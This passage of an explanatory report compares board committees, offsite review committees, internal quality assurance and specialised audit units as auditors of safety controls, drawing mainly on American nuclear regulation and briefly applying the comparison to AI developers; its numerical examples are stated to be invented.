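# Who should audit safety controls: board committees, internal quality assurance or specialised audit units

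## What a safety audit checks and who can carry it out

A safety audit is a planned check of the safeguards that protect people from a hazardous technology. Nuclear operators, oil companies, mines, airlines and hospitals audit their own safeguards, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face the same task with a much shorter history to draw on. Regulators and outside firms also check safeguards, but only on visits, whereas the company's own people have the records, the keys and daily contact with the equipment. Which of those people should do the auditing is a long-running question in industrial safety. Companies usually give the work to a committee at board or corporate level, to quality assurance staff inside the operation, to a specialised audit unit that reports above the managers it audits, or to some combination of these.

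A safety audit checks safety controls, which are devices, procedures or software safeguards meant to prevent a hazardous event or limit its harm. Examples include a relief valve that opens before a vessel bursts, a permit system that bars work on a pipe until an operator has isolated it, and a filter that stops an AI model from helping with a weapon. Many controls sit idle most of the time, which makes their defects hard to notice. A failed feed pump stops production, but a relief valve can rust shut with no visible effect until the pressure rises.

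A safety audit is a planned check in which people who do not run a control find out whether it exists, whether it works and whether anyone maintains it. A control can fail any one of these checks. The drawings may show a valve that a contractor removed years ago. The valve may be in place but set to the wrong pressure. Or it may work today but not be on any maintenance schedule.

IISE's *Z94.16*, an engineering institute's glossary of quality terms, gives a similarly broad definition. In a quality audit, independent examiners establish whether activities comply with the planned arrangements, whether people have put those arrangements into effect, and whether the arrangements are fit to achieve their objectives. Much auditing omits the last of these checks. In a compliance audit, the auditors check whether people followed written requirements. In a performance-based audit, they observe or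 test the control to see whether it works. A valve can pass a compliance audit and still not open in an emergency if the written procedure prescribes a test at the wrong pressure.

### Inspections, investigations and model evaluations

An inspector examines a particular item to accept it, reject it or keep a process within its limits, while an auditor examines whether the whole arrangement, including the inspectors, can be relied on. The National Research Council's *Inspection and Other Strategies for Assuring Quality in Government Construction* (1991) defines an audit in its glossary as a formal, independent examination of conformance, excluding inspection for process control or product acceptance. Usage elsewhere is looser. ASQ's *What Is Auditing?*, a quality society's guide, includes inspection among the things auditors do on site. The two usages can be reconciled because the same physical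 act can serve either purpose. A technician who tests twenty valves to release them for service is inspecting them, while an auditor might test the same twenty to find out whether the testing programme catches bad valves.

Investigators know that something went wrong and work backwards to the reason, whereas auditors do not know whether anything has gone wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates the two activities in its guidance for nuclear operators. Its *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) treats supervisors' inspections and the root-cause analysis of events as routine monitoring, and audit and review as periodic assessments of the whole system for managing safety. An investigation into a failed control usually turns up the earlier audits that missed the problem, and much of what is known about the quality of safety audits comes from such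 investigations.

In AI, audits are also confused with model evaluations. An evaluator measures some property of a model, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack. The result describes the hazard but doesn't show whether the company's safeguards would contain it. If the evaluator attacks the safeguards to see whether they hold, the results can be used as evidence in a performance-based audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, defines "evaluation" as any measurement or analysis of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" as confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. It uses "assessment" to cover both, and defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based kind of assessment.

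In practice, it can be unclear whether an organisation counts as an auditor. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett treats METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an auditor for the purposes of his argument, but notes that METR does not see itself as one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses its central term only for third parties with deep access to non-public information. In the ordinary sense, an external auditor is any outside person or firm engaged to check a company's controls. The paper's reason for wanting both outsiders and access applies to internal auditors too. Company staff can see a great deal, but readers discount their statements because of the conflict of interest. Outsiders who may not have that conflict often cannot see enough. Each of the internal arrangements is meant to keep the insider's access while adding some of the outsider's independence.

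### The three arrangements

The highest-level body is the board committee, a group of company directors whom the board charges with overseeing safety or risk. Its members can summon the chief executive and ask for money, but they seldom see the equipment. *The Three Lines Model*, an explainer from the Institute of Internal Auditors, describes board members as commonly removed from the activity, meeting a few times a year while holding other jobs. Nuclear power also has offsite review committees, which outsiders easily mistake for board committees. An offsite review committee is a part-time panel of senior experts from outside the plant's line management, and it usually advises senior executives. It is a corporate body, but it is neither the board nor a committee of the board. Its members have more engineering knowledge than most directors but less formal power.

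Internal quality assurance (QA) consists of permanent staff inside the operating organisation who audit work against written requirements. The IISE glossary defines quality assurance much more widely, as all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence in a product or service, and QA departments often do more than audit. Their auditors are on site all year and know the procedures. They can check many activities because that is their job and the requirements give them definite criteria. Regulation makes such audits compulsory in the American nuclear industry. The IAEA describes quality audits as a measure of whether the documented safety management system is adequate and effective, including whether task procedures are adequate and whether people follow them. It also warns that a quality management system does not in itself ensure an effective system for managing safety.

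A specialised audit unit is a full-time internal team with technical expertise that audits controls and reports outside the management it audits. The IAEA's 1999 guidance recommended a similar arrangement for large nuclear organisations, with independent internal units responsible for surveillance of nuclear safety. Under the IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), written for visiting experts who review nuclear companies, corporate oversight should be fully independent of the operational line, and the people who do it need adequate resources, enough authority, and direct access to senior management up to the board of directors. A unit may lack one or more of these even if it is called a specialised audit unit.

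An auditor's reporting line matters a great deal. It is the person or body that receives the auditor's findings and decides the auditor's pay and career. One person does both in a simple organisation, but a large one can split the roles. For example, a head of audit may present findings to directors but have a salary review with an executive.

### Where each arrangement falls in the Three Lines Model

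The standard description of these roles is the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) introduced it in a position paper as a revision of an older scheme, the "Three Lines of Defense", and updated the paper in 2024. The first line is operating management, which delivers the product and owns the risk. The second line is staff who help manage risk by supplying expertise and by monitoring and challenging the first line. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and advice. The governing body, usually a board of directors, sits above all three lines and answers to the company's stakeholders.

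The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) lists quality assurance (QA) as a second-line role, and says such roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". Even a QA manager who reports directly to the board belongs to management, because supporting and challenging the first line is part of how management makes its decisions. But according to the IIA's explainer, second-line staff who only monitor, assess and report are in effect playing a third-line role, though perhaps with less independence. This no longer applies once they also set policy or fix risk limits, because they are then taking part in the work they assess.

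A board committee is part of the governing body, which the IIA's Three Lines Model leaves unnumbered to avoid confusion, though the IIA acknowledges that it is logically a line too. A specialised audit unit is in the third line if it is accountable to the board and has no responsibility for what it audits. It can sit outside the internal audit department, since the IIA allows for separate third-line functions such as oversight, inspection and investigation. If the unit answers only to the chief executive, it is better described as second line, even if its engineers are highly skilled.

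The offsite review committee is the hardest to place in the three lines model. Its members resemble the third line because they do no operating work and make no risk decisions. But a panel that advises executives lacks the accountability to the board that the IIA treats as the basis of third-line independence. The committee therefore belongs between the second and third lines, and is closer to the third the more freely it can take its findings to directors.

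The IIA sets out what independence requires for the third line. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, can meet them without management present, and approves and funds the audit plan. The auditors have unrestricted access to people, resources and data. They do not give assurance on any activity they are, or recently were, responsible for. If the board wants independent assurance on such an activity, a qualified third party has to provide it.

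People use "internal audit" in two senses. Schuett distinguishes the corporate function that evaluates risk management and reports directly to the board from any audit that insiders perform. A QA audit is internal only in the second, looser sense. Schuett also reports that most listed companies have implemented the Three Lines Model and that it has drawn criticism, some of which led to the 2020 revision. According to the IIA's explainer, critics had complained that "lines" suggested silos and a fixed sequence of checks. The new version describes roles instead, which one team or even one person can combine.

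The EU's AI Code of Practice divides the work along similar lines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories assign and document responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, written for security professionals, lists the levels that hold this responsibility, from the supervisory body down to operational teams. It also lists internal and external assurance providers, each qualified with "if available".

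The IIA holds that internal audit provides the most objective assurance available inside a company. The IIA is the internal auditors' own professional body, so it is not a neutral source, but its reasoning about independence is sound. An independent auditor can still look in the wrong place or fail to recognise a cracked weld. Schuett similarly concedes that the benefits of internal audit at AI developers depend on whether the people doing it can identify ineffective practices.

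### Thoroughness in four steps

An audit is thorough to the extent that it covers the controls that matter, detects their defects, reports them candidly and gets them corrected. Putting numbers on these four steps makes the arrangements easier to compare. The measure below was devised for this report and does not come from any standard or study.

Take all the important defects in a company's safety controls at some moment. Let *c* be the share that falls within the audit's scope. Let *d* be the share of those that the auditors detect, *r* the share of detected defects that they report candidly, and *f* the share of reported defects that somebody then corrects. Each share applies only to what survived the step before, so the chance that the audit leads to the correction of any given defect is

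c × d × r × f

Under the IAEA's guidance, operators should track corrective actions to completion and then review whether the work dealt with the problem. This supports a strict reading of the last term, in which closing a ticket does not by itself count as a correction.

The figures in the table are invented. They describe a plausible company, not a measured one.

| Body | In scope (c) | Detected (d) | Reported candidly (r) | Corrected (f) | Chance of correction |
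|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal QA | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.108 |
| Offsite review committee | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.068 |
| Specialised audit unit | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.202 |

In this company, the QA staff check almost everything, but they look mostly at paperwork and so miss most of the problems. The plant's managers act on half of what they report. The offsite committee reports frankly to people who can order repairs, but it sees very little. The specialised unit checks less than half as much as QA but has better engineers, and its score is nearly double QA's.

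That ranking is fragile. If the managers acted on every QA finding, QA would rise to 0.216 and take first place, without any auditor having become more skilled or more independent. Doubling QA's detection rate to 0.6 would do exactly as much. High scores elsewhere cannot make up for a bad step, because a product of shares is never larger than the smallest of them: a committee that looks at a fifth of the defects cannot bring about the correction of more than a fifth, however eminent its members. So the ranking depends on where each body is weakest, and a general argument that one arrangement beats another needs evidence about those weak steps. (The measure also ignores false alarms, cost and delay, and it counts every important defect equally.)

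Companies rarely have to choose only one body, and the bodies can help each other. If the offsite committee uses its influence to get QA findings fixed, and QA's correction rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, QA's score rises from 0.108 to 0.194. That gain of 0.086 is more than the committee achieves with its own findings.

If the three bodies work side by side and their misses are independent, meaning that one body's failure on a defect does not change the odds that another fails on it, the chance that all three miss it is 0.892 × 0.932 × 0.798, or about 0.66. Together they then get about 0.34 of the defects corrected. At the other extreme, QA and the committee might catch only defects that the specialised unit would have caught anyway. The total would then stay at 0.202, the same as for the specialised unit alone, although the company pays for all three teams.

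In real companies the result may be below 0.34, because the bodies tend to share their sources. The IIA observes that the governing body relies on reports from management, internal audit and others, and it allows internal audit to consider assurance from other providers. This avoids duplicated work, but it also means that a false entry in a maintenance log can pass from the QA auditor to the specialised unit's file and then to the directors' papers, where three groups appear to have confirmed it.

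Another invented example shows the damage shared records can do. Suppose a quarter of the defects leave no trace in the plant's records, all three bodies work from those records, and their individual scores stay the same. The combined share of defects corrected in one round falls only from 0.34 to 0.32. The gap widens if the audits are repeated ten times, on the generous assumption that each round is a fresh draw with the same odds. With independent misses, about 98% of the original defects are corrected. With shared records, the figure levels off at 75%, and further rounds cannot raise it until someone tests the equipment.

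## The case for board committees and offsite review committees

The case for high-level committees starts from the fact that repairing a defect can take more authority than finding it. An auditor inside a plant who discovers a faulty relief valve can report it, but replacing the valve may mean stopping production for a week, and somebody with authority over the plant's managers may have to insist on it. Directors have that authority because they appoint the chief executive and approve the budget. A manager who ignores a board committee therefore takes a personal risk that ignoring a QA report would not carry.

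Directors are also under less pressure to meet production targets. A plant manager who must meet an output figure by the end of the month has a reason to think a valve test can wait, and may sincerely believe it. Directors want profits too, but they usually look at the company over years, and a serious accident could cost more than many months of output. Much of this difference disappears if the directors' own pay depends on this year's results.

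A committee above the plants can compare them. Suppose a company has six plants, and in one year the same model of valve sticks once at every plant. Each manager sees a single failure and may put it down to bad luck. A corporate committee that reads all six reports sees a pattern and can ask for tests on every valve of that model. The QA staff at any one plant could not see the pattern unless the plants shared their findings.

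Few directors could say why a valve stuck, or whether the proposed repair would work. An offsite review committee supplies this expertise, since its members have usually run or designed similar plants. Holtec, which owns the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, says its own committee draws members from inside and outside the company. It says their reviews "transcend day-to-day management pressures" and give senior executives an unvarnished view of safety trends, which is meant to prevent complacency.

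The experts can only advise, so the arrangement is strongest if they can take a finding to the directors when executives don't act on it. The IAEA's 2022 guidelines call for such a route. Under these guidelines, the people who carry out corporate oversight look for potential safety issues at the plants and assess whether the company's management system works.

### How an offsite committee worked at Point Beach

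The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American nuclear plants. A licence change that NRC (1976) approved for Point Beach, a two-reactor plant in Wisconsin, shows in detail how an offsite committee operated. The committee's rules were part of the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits and administrative rules in its licence, so the owners could not drop the committee without asking the regulator.

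The committee had at least five regular members, all with experience in some part of the nuclear industry. At least two had to come from outside the two power companies that held the licence. The vice president responsible for the plant appointed the regular members and also sat on the committee. The chair could bring in consultants when the members needed expert advice.

After the plant's first year of operation, the committee had to meet only twice a year, about six months apart. A quorum was the chair, or a designated alternate, and three other members. Only a minority of the quorum, so at most one of the four, could have line responsibility for running the plant. This kept the plant's managers from outvoting the other members, but it did not require any outside members to attend.

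The committee had two jobs. The first was to review particular decisions and events, including proposed changes to the licence, violations of rules that mattered for nuclear safety, significant malfunctions, and any sign of an unexpected weakness in the design of safety equipment. When staff had changed equipment or procedures without first asking the NRC, the committee also checked the plant's reasoning to confirm that this was allowed.

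Much of this material came from a second committee at the plant, called the Manager's Supervisory Staff. The plant's manager chaired it, and its members included the heads of operations and maintenance. It met every month and advised the manager on nuclear safety. If most members disagreed with the manager, the manager's decision stood, but the minutes had to record the disagreement and go to the offsite committee and the vice president. This rule was valuable because head office would learn of the dispute even if an overruled engineer lacked the courage to complain.

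The committee also carried out audits. The licence listed five subjects to audit and set a minimum frequency for each, and the vice president could add more.

| Subject of the audit | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant operated within its technical specifications and licence conditions | Once a year |
| Performance, training and qualifications of the licensed operators | Once a year |
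| Results of actions to correct deficiencies that affected nuclear safety | Twice a year |
| Results of the QA department's quarterly audits | Once every two years |
| Emergency plan and its procedures | Once every two years |

These audits took place "under the cognizance" of the committee, which meant that the committee had to make sure they were done, but its members did not have to do them personally. Five or six people who met twice a year could hardly have done the audits themselves. So the committee spent much of its time reviewing other people's checks. It read the plant committee's minutes, oversaw audits that others carried out, and examined the results of the QA department's own audits.

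Auditing the auditors is useful because a QA department that tests the wrong things will not discover this by repeating the same tests, and its staff may be the last to notice. But at Point Beach, the QA department audited every quarter and the committee had to look at the results only once every two years, so eight audits could share the same flaw before the committee saw any of them. The committee also depended on the QA department's account of what it had found.

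The most frequent audits on the list were of corrective actions. These suited the committee because a small group can track from one meeting to the next whether a plant has made the repairs it promised, and the findings went to an executive who could act on them. Of the four steps of a thorough audit, the committee was best placed to improve the last, correction.

The committee's weak point was that the vice president who chose its members, sat with them and received their reports was also the plant manager's superior. A serious finding about the plant was therefore a finding about the vice president's own area of responsibility. The audit reports also went to the managers of the areas concerned, but the committee had no stated route to the directors. The committee fell short of the standard the IAEA later set, which was full independence from the operating line, although two members came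 from outside and none needed to fear for a career at the plant.

### From licence condition to company choice

Over the following decades, the NRC gave companies more freedom to decide how to organise these reviews, starting with where the rules were kept. Companies had often requested licence amendments simply because they had reorganised a department, and each request took both sides time. In *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995), a letter to all reactor licence holders, NRC staff explained that a company could move its review and audit requirements from the technical specifications to its quality assurance plan. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's *Quality Assurance Topical Report*, for example, includes the review functions of the company's Nuclear Safety Review Board in an appendix.

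The move let companies set the interval between audits according to how well each part of the plant was performing, up to a maximum of two years, though they still needed the NRC's approval to reduce a commitment in the quality assurance plan. Point Beach, for example, could conduct a formerly annual audit every two years if the plant's record was good. The danger is that a record can look good because earlier audits were poor. The NRC made exceptions for emergency and security plans, whose audit intervals were fixed by regulation, and for the time being it still required a fire protection audit by outside consultants every three years.

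A larger change came in 2005, when the NRC allowed Nuclear Management Company, which operated six plants including Point Beach and Palisades, to stop using its offsite committees as independent review bodies. The NRC granted the company's request as part of an initiative to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden, and noted that other companies could adopt the same arrangement if the reasons for the approval applied to their plants (*Approval of Nuclear Management Company Request for a Reduction in Commitment*, 2005).

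Nuclear Management Company had set out its case in its *Response to NRC Staff Request for Additional Information* (2004). NRC staff had asked who would take over each of the offsite committee's tasks, and how those people would be independent. Most of the tasks went to the Plant Operating Review Committee at each plant and to Nuclear Oversight, the company's own audit organisation. The table compares the new arrangement with the older rules at Point Beach.

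| Task | Point Beach licence, 1976 | Arrangement approved in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the safety of changes to equipment | Offsite committee | Plant committee, before the change |
| Review changes to procedures | Offsite committee | A qualified person other than the author; Nuclear Oversight checks a selection |
| Review violations and serious events | Offsite committee | Plant committee |
| Check corrective actions for significant problems | Audit under the offsite committee, twice a year | Plant committee and Nuclear Oversight together |
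| Check the auditors | Offsite committee, at least every two years | Periodic assessments of Nuclear Oversight |
| Look into a subject of special concern | Any area the vice president chooses | At least one focused review per plant each year, on a subject managers choose |

The new arrangement had some advantages. The plant committee would examine a change before anyone made it, whereas a panel that meets twice a year will often see the paperwork only afterwards. The reviewers would also know the equipment. And the company had another way to get outsiders to check its auditors, through the Nuclear Industry Evaluation Program, in which nearly all American nuclear operators took part. Every one or two years, experienced managers assessed whether a company's oversight staff were finding problems and early signs of them, and whether the company then dealt with what they found.

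Much of the disagreement over such a change is about what "independent" means. The industry standard behind these rules, published in 1976, defined an independent review as one done by people not directly responsible for the work. Nuclear Management Company argued that its plant committee met this definition because most of the members reviewing any item would not have been responsible for it. A head of maintenance can be independent in this sense when reviewing a change proposed by the operations department. But maintenance and operations may both report to the same site manager, and both may suffer if the reactor stays shut for another week. The outside members of an offsite committee were independent of the plant as well as the work under review.

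The NRC treated freedom from cost and schedule pressure as a primary objective of independent review, and the company added a rule that a member with a likely conflict of this kind had to transfer their vote on the item to someone else. The rule deals with a member who is responsible for the item under review, but it does less about pressure that everyone at the plant feels.

The company offered the annual focused review as a late addition in November 2004. It restored some of the outside view, since the team had to be independent of the departments it examined and could include consultants. But plant and corporate managers chose the subject, timing, scope and team, whereas the old licence had fixed most of the subjects in advance. A manager who wanted to avoid scrutiny of the emergency pumps could not have removed corrective actions from the offsite committee's list, but could now commission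 a review of something else.

The NRC concluded that other groups at the plants could adequately and independently review the matters on the list. This is good evidence that the regulator did not consider the offsite committee essential for those tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the other groups would be as thorough as the committee, because one adequate arrangement can still find more defects than another.

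### The industry's proposal to scale the committees down

The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, later proposed a similar change for plants in general. Its efficiency bulletin EB 16-23, *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, has three phases. In the first, companies remove the formal licensing requirement for the committee. In the other two, they reduce the committee to what they need to meet an objective on corporate independent oversight set by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry polices its own standards.

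The stated aim is efficient outside oversight that gives an accurate picture of the plant's performance, and the Nuclear Energy Institute expects that companies will be able to plan and target the committee's work better. There is a good argument for this, because a part-time panel has few days and a fixed list of reviews can use them up. A shorter list would let members focus on the plant's problems. If they must read every proposed licence amendment, including the trivial ones, they have less time to walk through the plant or ask why the same pump has failed three times.

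The argument depends on who chooses the committee's subjects. A shorter list gives the committee more power if it chooses them itself, but if the plant's managers choose, it loses its main protection against being steered. Removing the licence requirement also changes the consequences of neglecting the committee. Under the 1976 rules, a company that failed to hold the meetings breached its licence. A company that falls short of an INPO objective may face an uncomfortable reckoning, but with its peers rather than a regulator.

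A companion bulletin, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment*, aims to provide the necessary oversight without redundancy while keeping the best level of outside perspective. These two goals can conflict. An outside panel may look redundant on an organisation chart, but it is valuable mainly because its members may notice what insiders no longer see, and this benefit is hard to show until they do.

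Offsite committees have survived, at least at some companies. Palisades was one of the six plants that received permission in 2005 to hand the committee's reviews to other groups. In 2026, under a new owner, Holtec, it has a Nuclear Safety Review Board. As Holtec describes it, the board's work is quite similar to the old Point Beach list. The board reviews significant events and equipment failures, evaluates design changes and licence amendments, and assesses whether the plant's corrective action programme works. It also examines safety culture, which the Point Beach list did not mention.

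The board's members show the kind of expertise these committees can attract. Its chair, Michael Rencheck, ran the Canadian nuclear operator Bruce Power for almost eight years. Joel Gebbie was chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power until 2022. Edward Callan managed a nuclear plant and later headed nuclear oversight at Exelon, and from 2022 to 2025 he chaired a maintenance subcommittee for the safety review board of another operator, TVA. People with these careers have seen many plants and are hard to mislead about how one works, but few companies could afford to employ them full time as auditors.

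They are also all former nuclear executives. Someone who has spent thirty years in an industry may share its blind spots, and people who sit on several companies' boards may carry the same assumptions from one to the next. A committee could reduce this risk by including a member from another hazardous industry, such as aviation or chemicals. The 1976 rules at Point Beach would have allowed someone without nuclear experience to take part only as a consultant.

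### What part-time members can see

The usual objection to both kinds of committee is that part-time members see what management shows them. Managers write the papers, arrange the tour and decide who gives the presentation. Even an honest manager who believes a problem is under control will naturally leave it out of a short briefing.

The committee's shortage of time makes this worse. Suppose five committee members each give ten days a year, while a QA department has ten auditors who each work 200 days. The committee then has 50 days and the department has 2,000. However experienced its members are, the committee can look at only a small part of the plant, so somebody has to select that part.

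Supporters reply that committee members do not have to rely on briefings, because they can visit the site. The 1976 industry standard, as Nuclear Management Company quotes it, defined a review to include observing plant operation. A visit is more useful if the members decide on the day which rooms to enter and whom to talk to. They may still miss defects in idle controls, which only a test would reveal.

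A committee can also have others investigate for it. At Point Beach, the chair could hire consultants and require the Manager's Supervisory Staff to carry out special investigations. The consultants were the better safeguard, since the supervisory staff would have been investigating their own plant under their own manager. A board committee can go further and employ a small technical staff to work year-round on questions that directors have time to raise only at meetings.

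The IIA wants directors to meet privately with the head of internal audit, and similar meetings would help an offsite committee too. A QA manager may say in private that the plant has postponed a repair four times, but leave it out of a presentation with the plant manager in the room. At Point Beach, some information reached the committee without anyone having to volunteer it, including the recorded disagreements. The plant also had to inform the committee's chair immediately if a reactor exceeded a safety limit.

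These replies are strong only if the committee controls what it examines. Suppose a plant has closed forty corrective actions since the last meeting, and eight of them did not fix the problem. The committee picks five at random and sends an engineer to test the equipment. If the engineer recognises any bad repair he or she tests, the chance of finding at least one of the eight is about 69%. With a sample of ten, it is about 92%. If the plant's managers pick the sample instead, the chance can be zero, because they have thirty-two good repairs to choose from.

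A part-time committee can learn a lot in a few days if it does not try to find every defect. Suppose eight of a plant's forty pieces of equipment were badly repaired. A sample of five that included one of them would miss the other seven, but it would give the committee enough reason to doubt the plant's records and ask for a check of all forty. Neither an offsite committee nor a board committee has the staff to test all forty itself.

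## The case for internal quality assurance

A QA department has enough staff to check all forty repairs. Its auditors work at the plant all year, so they can spread the checks over several months, go back to any repair that looked doubtful, and watch technicians at work instead of reading about it afterwards. Managers can tidy up a plant for a committee's visit, but they will find it much harder to keep up appearances for auditors who are there every day.

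Auditors who have spent years at a plant also know how its people actually work. They may know that one procedure is so awkward that crews skip a step, or that a storeroom mixes old parts with new ones. An outside expert who knows far more about pumps could still need weeks to learn this.

Because auditors follow written requirements, they also check subjects that few experts would choose, such as the calibration of pressure gauges. A committee with a few days a year is unlikely to spend a day on that. But a technician who sets relief valves with a faulty gauge will set them all wrongly, and a routine audit could reveal the error before anyone needs the valves.

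Repeating audits raises the chance of finding a defect. Suppose 200 circuit breakers supply a plant's emergency equipment, and five would fail to close. Auditors who test 20 breakers at random have a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. If they test a different 20 each quarter, the chance reaches 92% by the end of the year. These odds apply only if they test the breakers and don't just read the test records. A fixed cycle also stops managers from putting off an audit when a department is in trouble and most needs one.

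### What the American nuclear rule requires

The NRC's *Appendix B to Part 50* has governed quality assurance at American nuclear plants since 1970. Its eighteen criteria range from design and purchasing to testing, repairs and record-keeping, and they apply to work on equipment that prevents serious accidents or limits their consequences.

The first criterion, on organisation, requires that people who carry out QA have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions have been implemented. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The company can choose its own organisational structure, but whoever is responsible for QA at a site must have direct access to the managers they need to do the job.

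*Quality Assurance During the Operations Phase*, the NRC's 1975 guide for staff reviewing licence applications, was more specific. The head of QA should report to someone at least as senior as the highest line manager directly responsible for the work, and designated QA staff should have written authority to stop unsatisfactory work. However, reviewers could let a plant's own QA staff report to the superintendent of the plant they audited, as long as a QA manager elsewhere in the company provided oversight through audits and inspections.

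The last of the eighteen criteria covers audits. Companies must carry out planned, periodic audits to verify compliance with every part of the QA programme and determine whether the programme is effective. Auditors must have appropriate training, have no direct responsibility for the area they audit, and follow written procedures or checklists. The managers responsible for the area must then review the results. The company must follow up where necessary, which includes auditing deficient areas again.

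The requirement to determine effectiveness allowed performance-based audits from the start. A department can show compliance by checking signatures, but it can hardly judge a maintenance programme effective without checking whether the breakers close.

### An audit from plan to re-audit

Stone & Webster, an engineering firm that helped design the Millstone 3 nuclear plant in Connecticut, explained its audit methods to the regulator in January 1985. A typical audit took up to twelve weeks from planning to final report, according to NRC's *Summary of Meeting to Discuss Need for Additional Design Verification Activities* (1985). The audit described here is invented, but it uses the firm's timetable and its guidance on writing findings.

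The auditors want to know whether maintenance is keeping the plant's 200 emergency breakers in working order. The manufacturer recommends an overhaul every five years. In the first three weeks, the auditors collect procedures and drawings, ask managers about any special concerns, choose a team and announce the dates.

The auditors also write the checklist, and what they find depends heavily on its questions. The checklist covers whether the plant's overhaul interval matches the manufacturer's, whether every breaker on the drawings appears in the maintenance schedule, and when each was last overhauled. It also includes a demonstration that the breaker closes on command. Without the question about the manufacturer's interval, the auditors could find perfect paperwork at a plant whose procedure required an overhaul every fifteen years.

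The auditors can examine 20 breakers. They choose the four that connect the emergency diesel generators, because their failure would do the most harm, and draw the other 16 at random. They don't tell the maintenance department which breakers they have chosen until the morning of the visit, so that nobody can prepare them.

The auditors spend weeks four and five on the field check. They compare the records with the serial numbers and dates on the breakers, interview the electricians and watch the tests. If they find three breakers with no record of an overhaul in nine years, they report the problem to the maintenance manager in what Stone & Webster called an action item, a written notice. A contractor may have overhauled the breakers and kept the records in another office.

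If there is no such explanation, the auditors have to decide what kind of finding to write. Stone & Webster's auditors recorded every discrepancy in their working papers but turned only some of them into formal findings. Under the firm's guidance, a few typing errors in otherwise sound documents probably did not deserve a formal finding. A wrong number in a structural calculation probably did, even though it had not affected the result, if another department seemed to have caused it by failing to pass on revised information. The same failure could have put wrong numbers into calculations that nobody had sampled.

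The team therefore asks why the three breakers were overdue. Suppose a clerk accidentally dropped them from the schedule when the plant changed its computer system. The finding should then be that the maintenance schedule is incomplete, with the three breakers as evidence. A finding about three late overhauls would lead to three overhauls but leave any other missing breakers off the schedule.

Managers see a draft in week eight, meet the auditors in week nine and receive the final report by week twelve. The draft lets them correct factual errors, but it also lets them argue for milder wording. In their response, they have to identify the cause of the problem, establish how far it extends, and commit to correcting it and preventing a repeat.

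The auditors return later to verify these actions. They can easily close the finding too early, because the maintenance department can send a revised schedule within a week, while a breaker may have to wait months for a shutdown. A new schedule only corrects a document, so a careful auditor waits for the overhauls, has the three breakers tested, and takes a fresh sample from the 180 that the first audit did not cover.

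### The 1998 count

The most damaging figures on nuclear QA come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, its nuclear safety engineer, Lochbaum (1998), looked at who had found the safety problems that came to light at ten American plants between November 1996 and January 1998. The plants included at least one from each of the nine categories of reactor and containment design then in use. For each plant, he reviewed about 50 reports from the owner and 25 from the NRC.

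The reports described more than 200 problems, and the plants' internal auditors had not found any of them. NRC inspectors had found 16%, and plant workers had found 15% during tests. The rest were discovered in other ways, such as when equipment broke. Only 58% of the problems were discovered at the first opportunity. Lochbaum concluded that the auditors were finding minor problems instead of serious ones, and recommended giving the auditors better training or incentives.

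Bad luck is unlikely to explain why auditors found none of the more than 200 problems. If auditors typically found just 2% of such problems, and each discovery was independent of the others, they would have less than a 2% chance of finding none in 200.

But the count could make QA look much worse than it was, because it covered only problems that reached the public record. Suppose 500 defects develop at ten plants, and internal auditors catch 300 of them while they are still too small to report. The other 200 grow until a pump fails or an inspector notices. The public record would include only those 200, even though the auditors had found 60% of the defects. Lochbaum acknowledged a version of this problem, noting that plants have to report difficulties but may not report successes.

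The records may also be wrong about who found a problem. If an auditor asks for a test and the equipment fails it, the problem may be recorded as found by testing. An advocacy group that campaigns for stricter regulation has some interest in reporting a striking result, although the facts in each case came from the owners and the regulator.

These limits are a weaker excuse for defects that had been present for years. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, the manufacturer specified maintenance every five years for the circuit breakers that controlled power to emergency equipment. After a breaker failed in 1987, the owner began a maintenance programme, but ended it in 1994 with a quarter of the breakers unexamined. NRC inspectors discovered the lapse in 1997, by which time the neglected breakers had gone 23 years without an overhaul. Some of these had to close for the emergency diesel generators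 to supply power.

Basic QA methods were enough to find this. An auditor who picked ten of Cooper's breakers at random in 1995 and looked up their maintenance history would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one that the programme had missed. The auditor would not have needed to test anything or know much about breakers. Perhaps nobody audited the breakers, or auditors compared the work with a plant procedure that left out the manufacturer's interval. In either case, comparing the plant's records with the manufacturer's instructions would have been enough to reveal the defect.

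LaSalle, a plant in Illinois, had a similar problem with control switches. In 1979, General Electric told the owner that more than 100 of them needed replacing. One of these switches caused a safety problem in 1990, and the owner replaced only that one. After another faulty switch made a cooling-water pump malfunction in late 1996, the owner had to replace nearly 1,150 more because they could also be faulty. A re-audit after the 1990 failure could have led to these replacements several years earlier if the auditors had asked what had happened to the other switches General Electric had identified.

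The count is good evidence that at some plants, serious defects lasted through many years of audits, including defects that an ordinary compliance audit could have revealed. But it is a poor measure of how many defects QA auditors found overall.

### From paperwork to equipment

NRC staff had been dissatisfied with paper-based QA for years before the count. Congress ordered a study after serious quality problems at several nuclear construction sites. In the resulting 1984 NRC report, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, Altman, Ankrum and Brach traced the main problems to utility managers who could not control their projects, partly because some project teams had little experience of nuclear construction.

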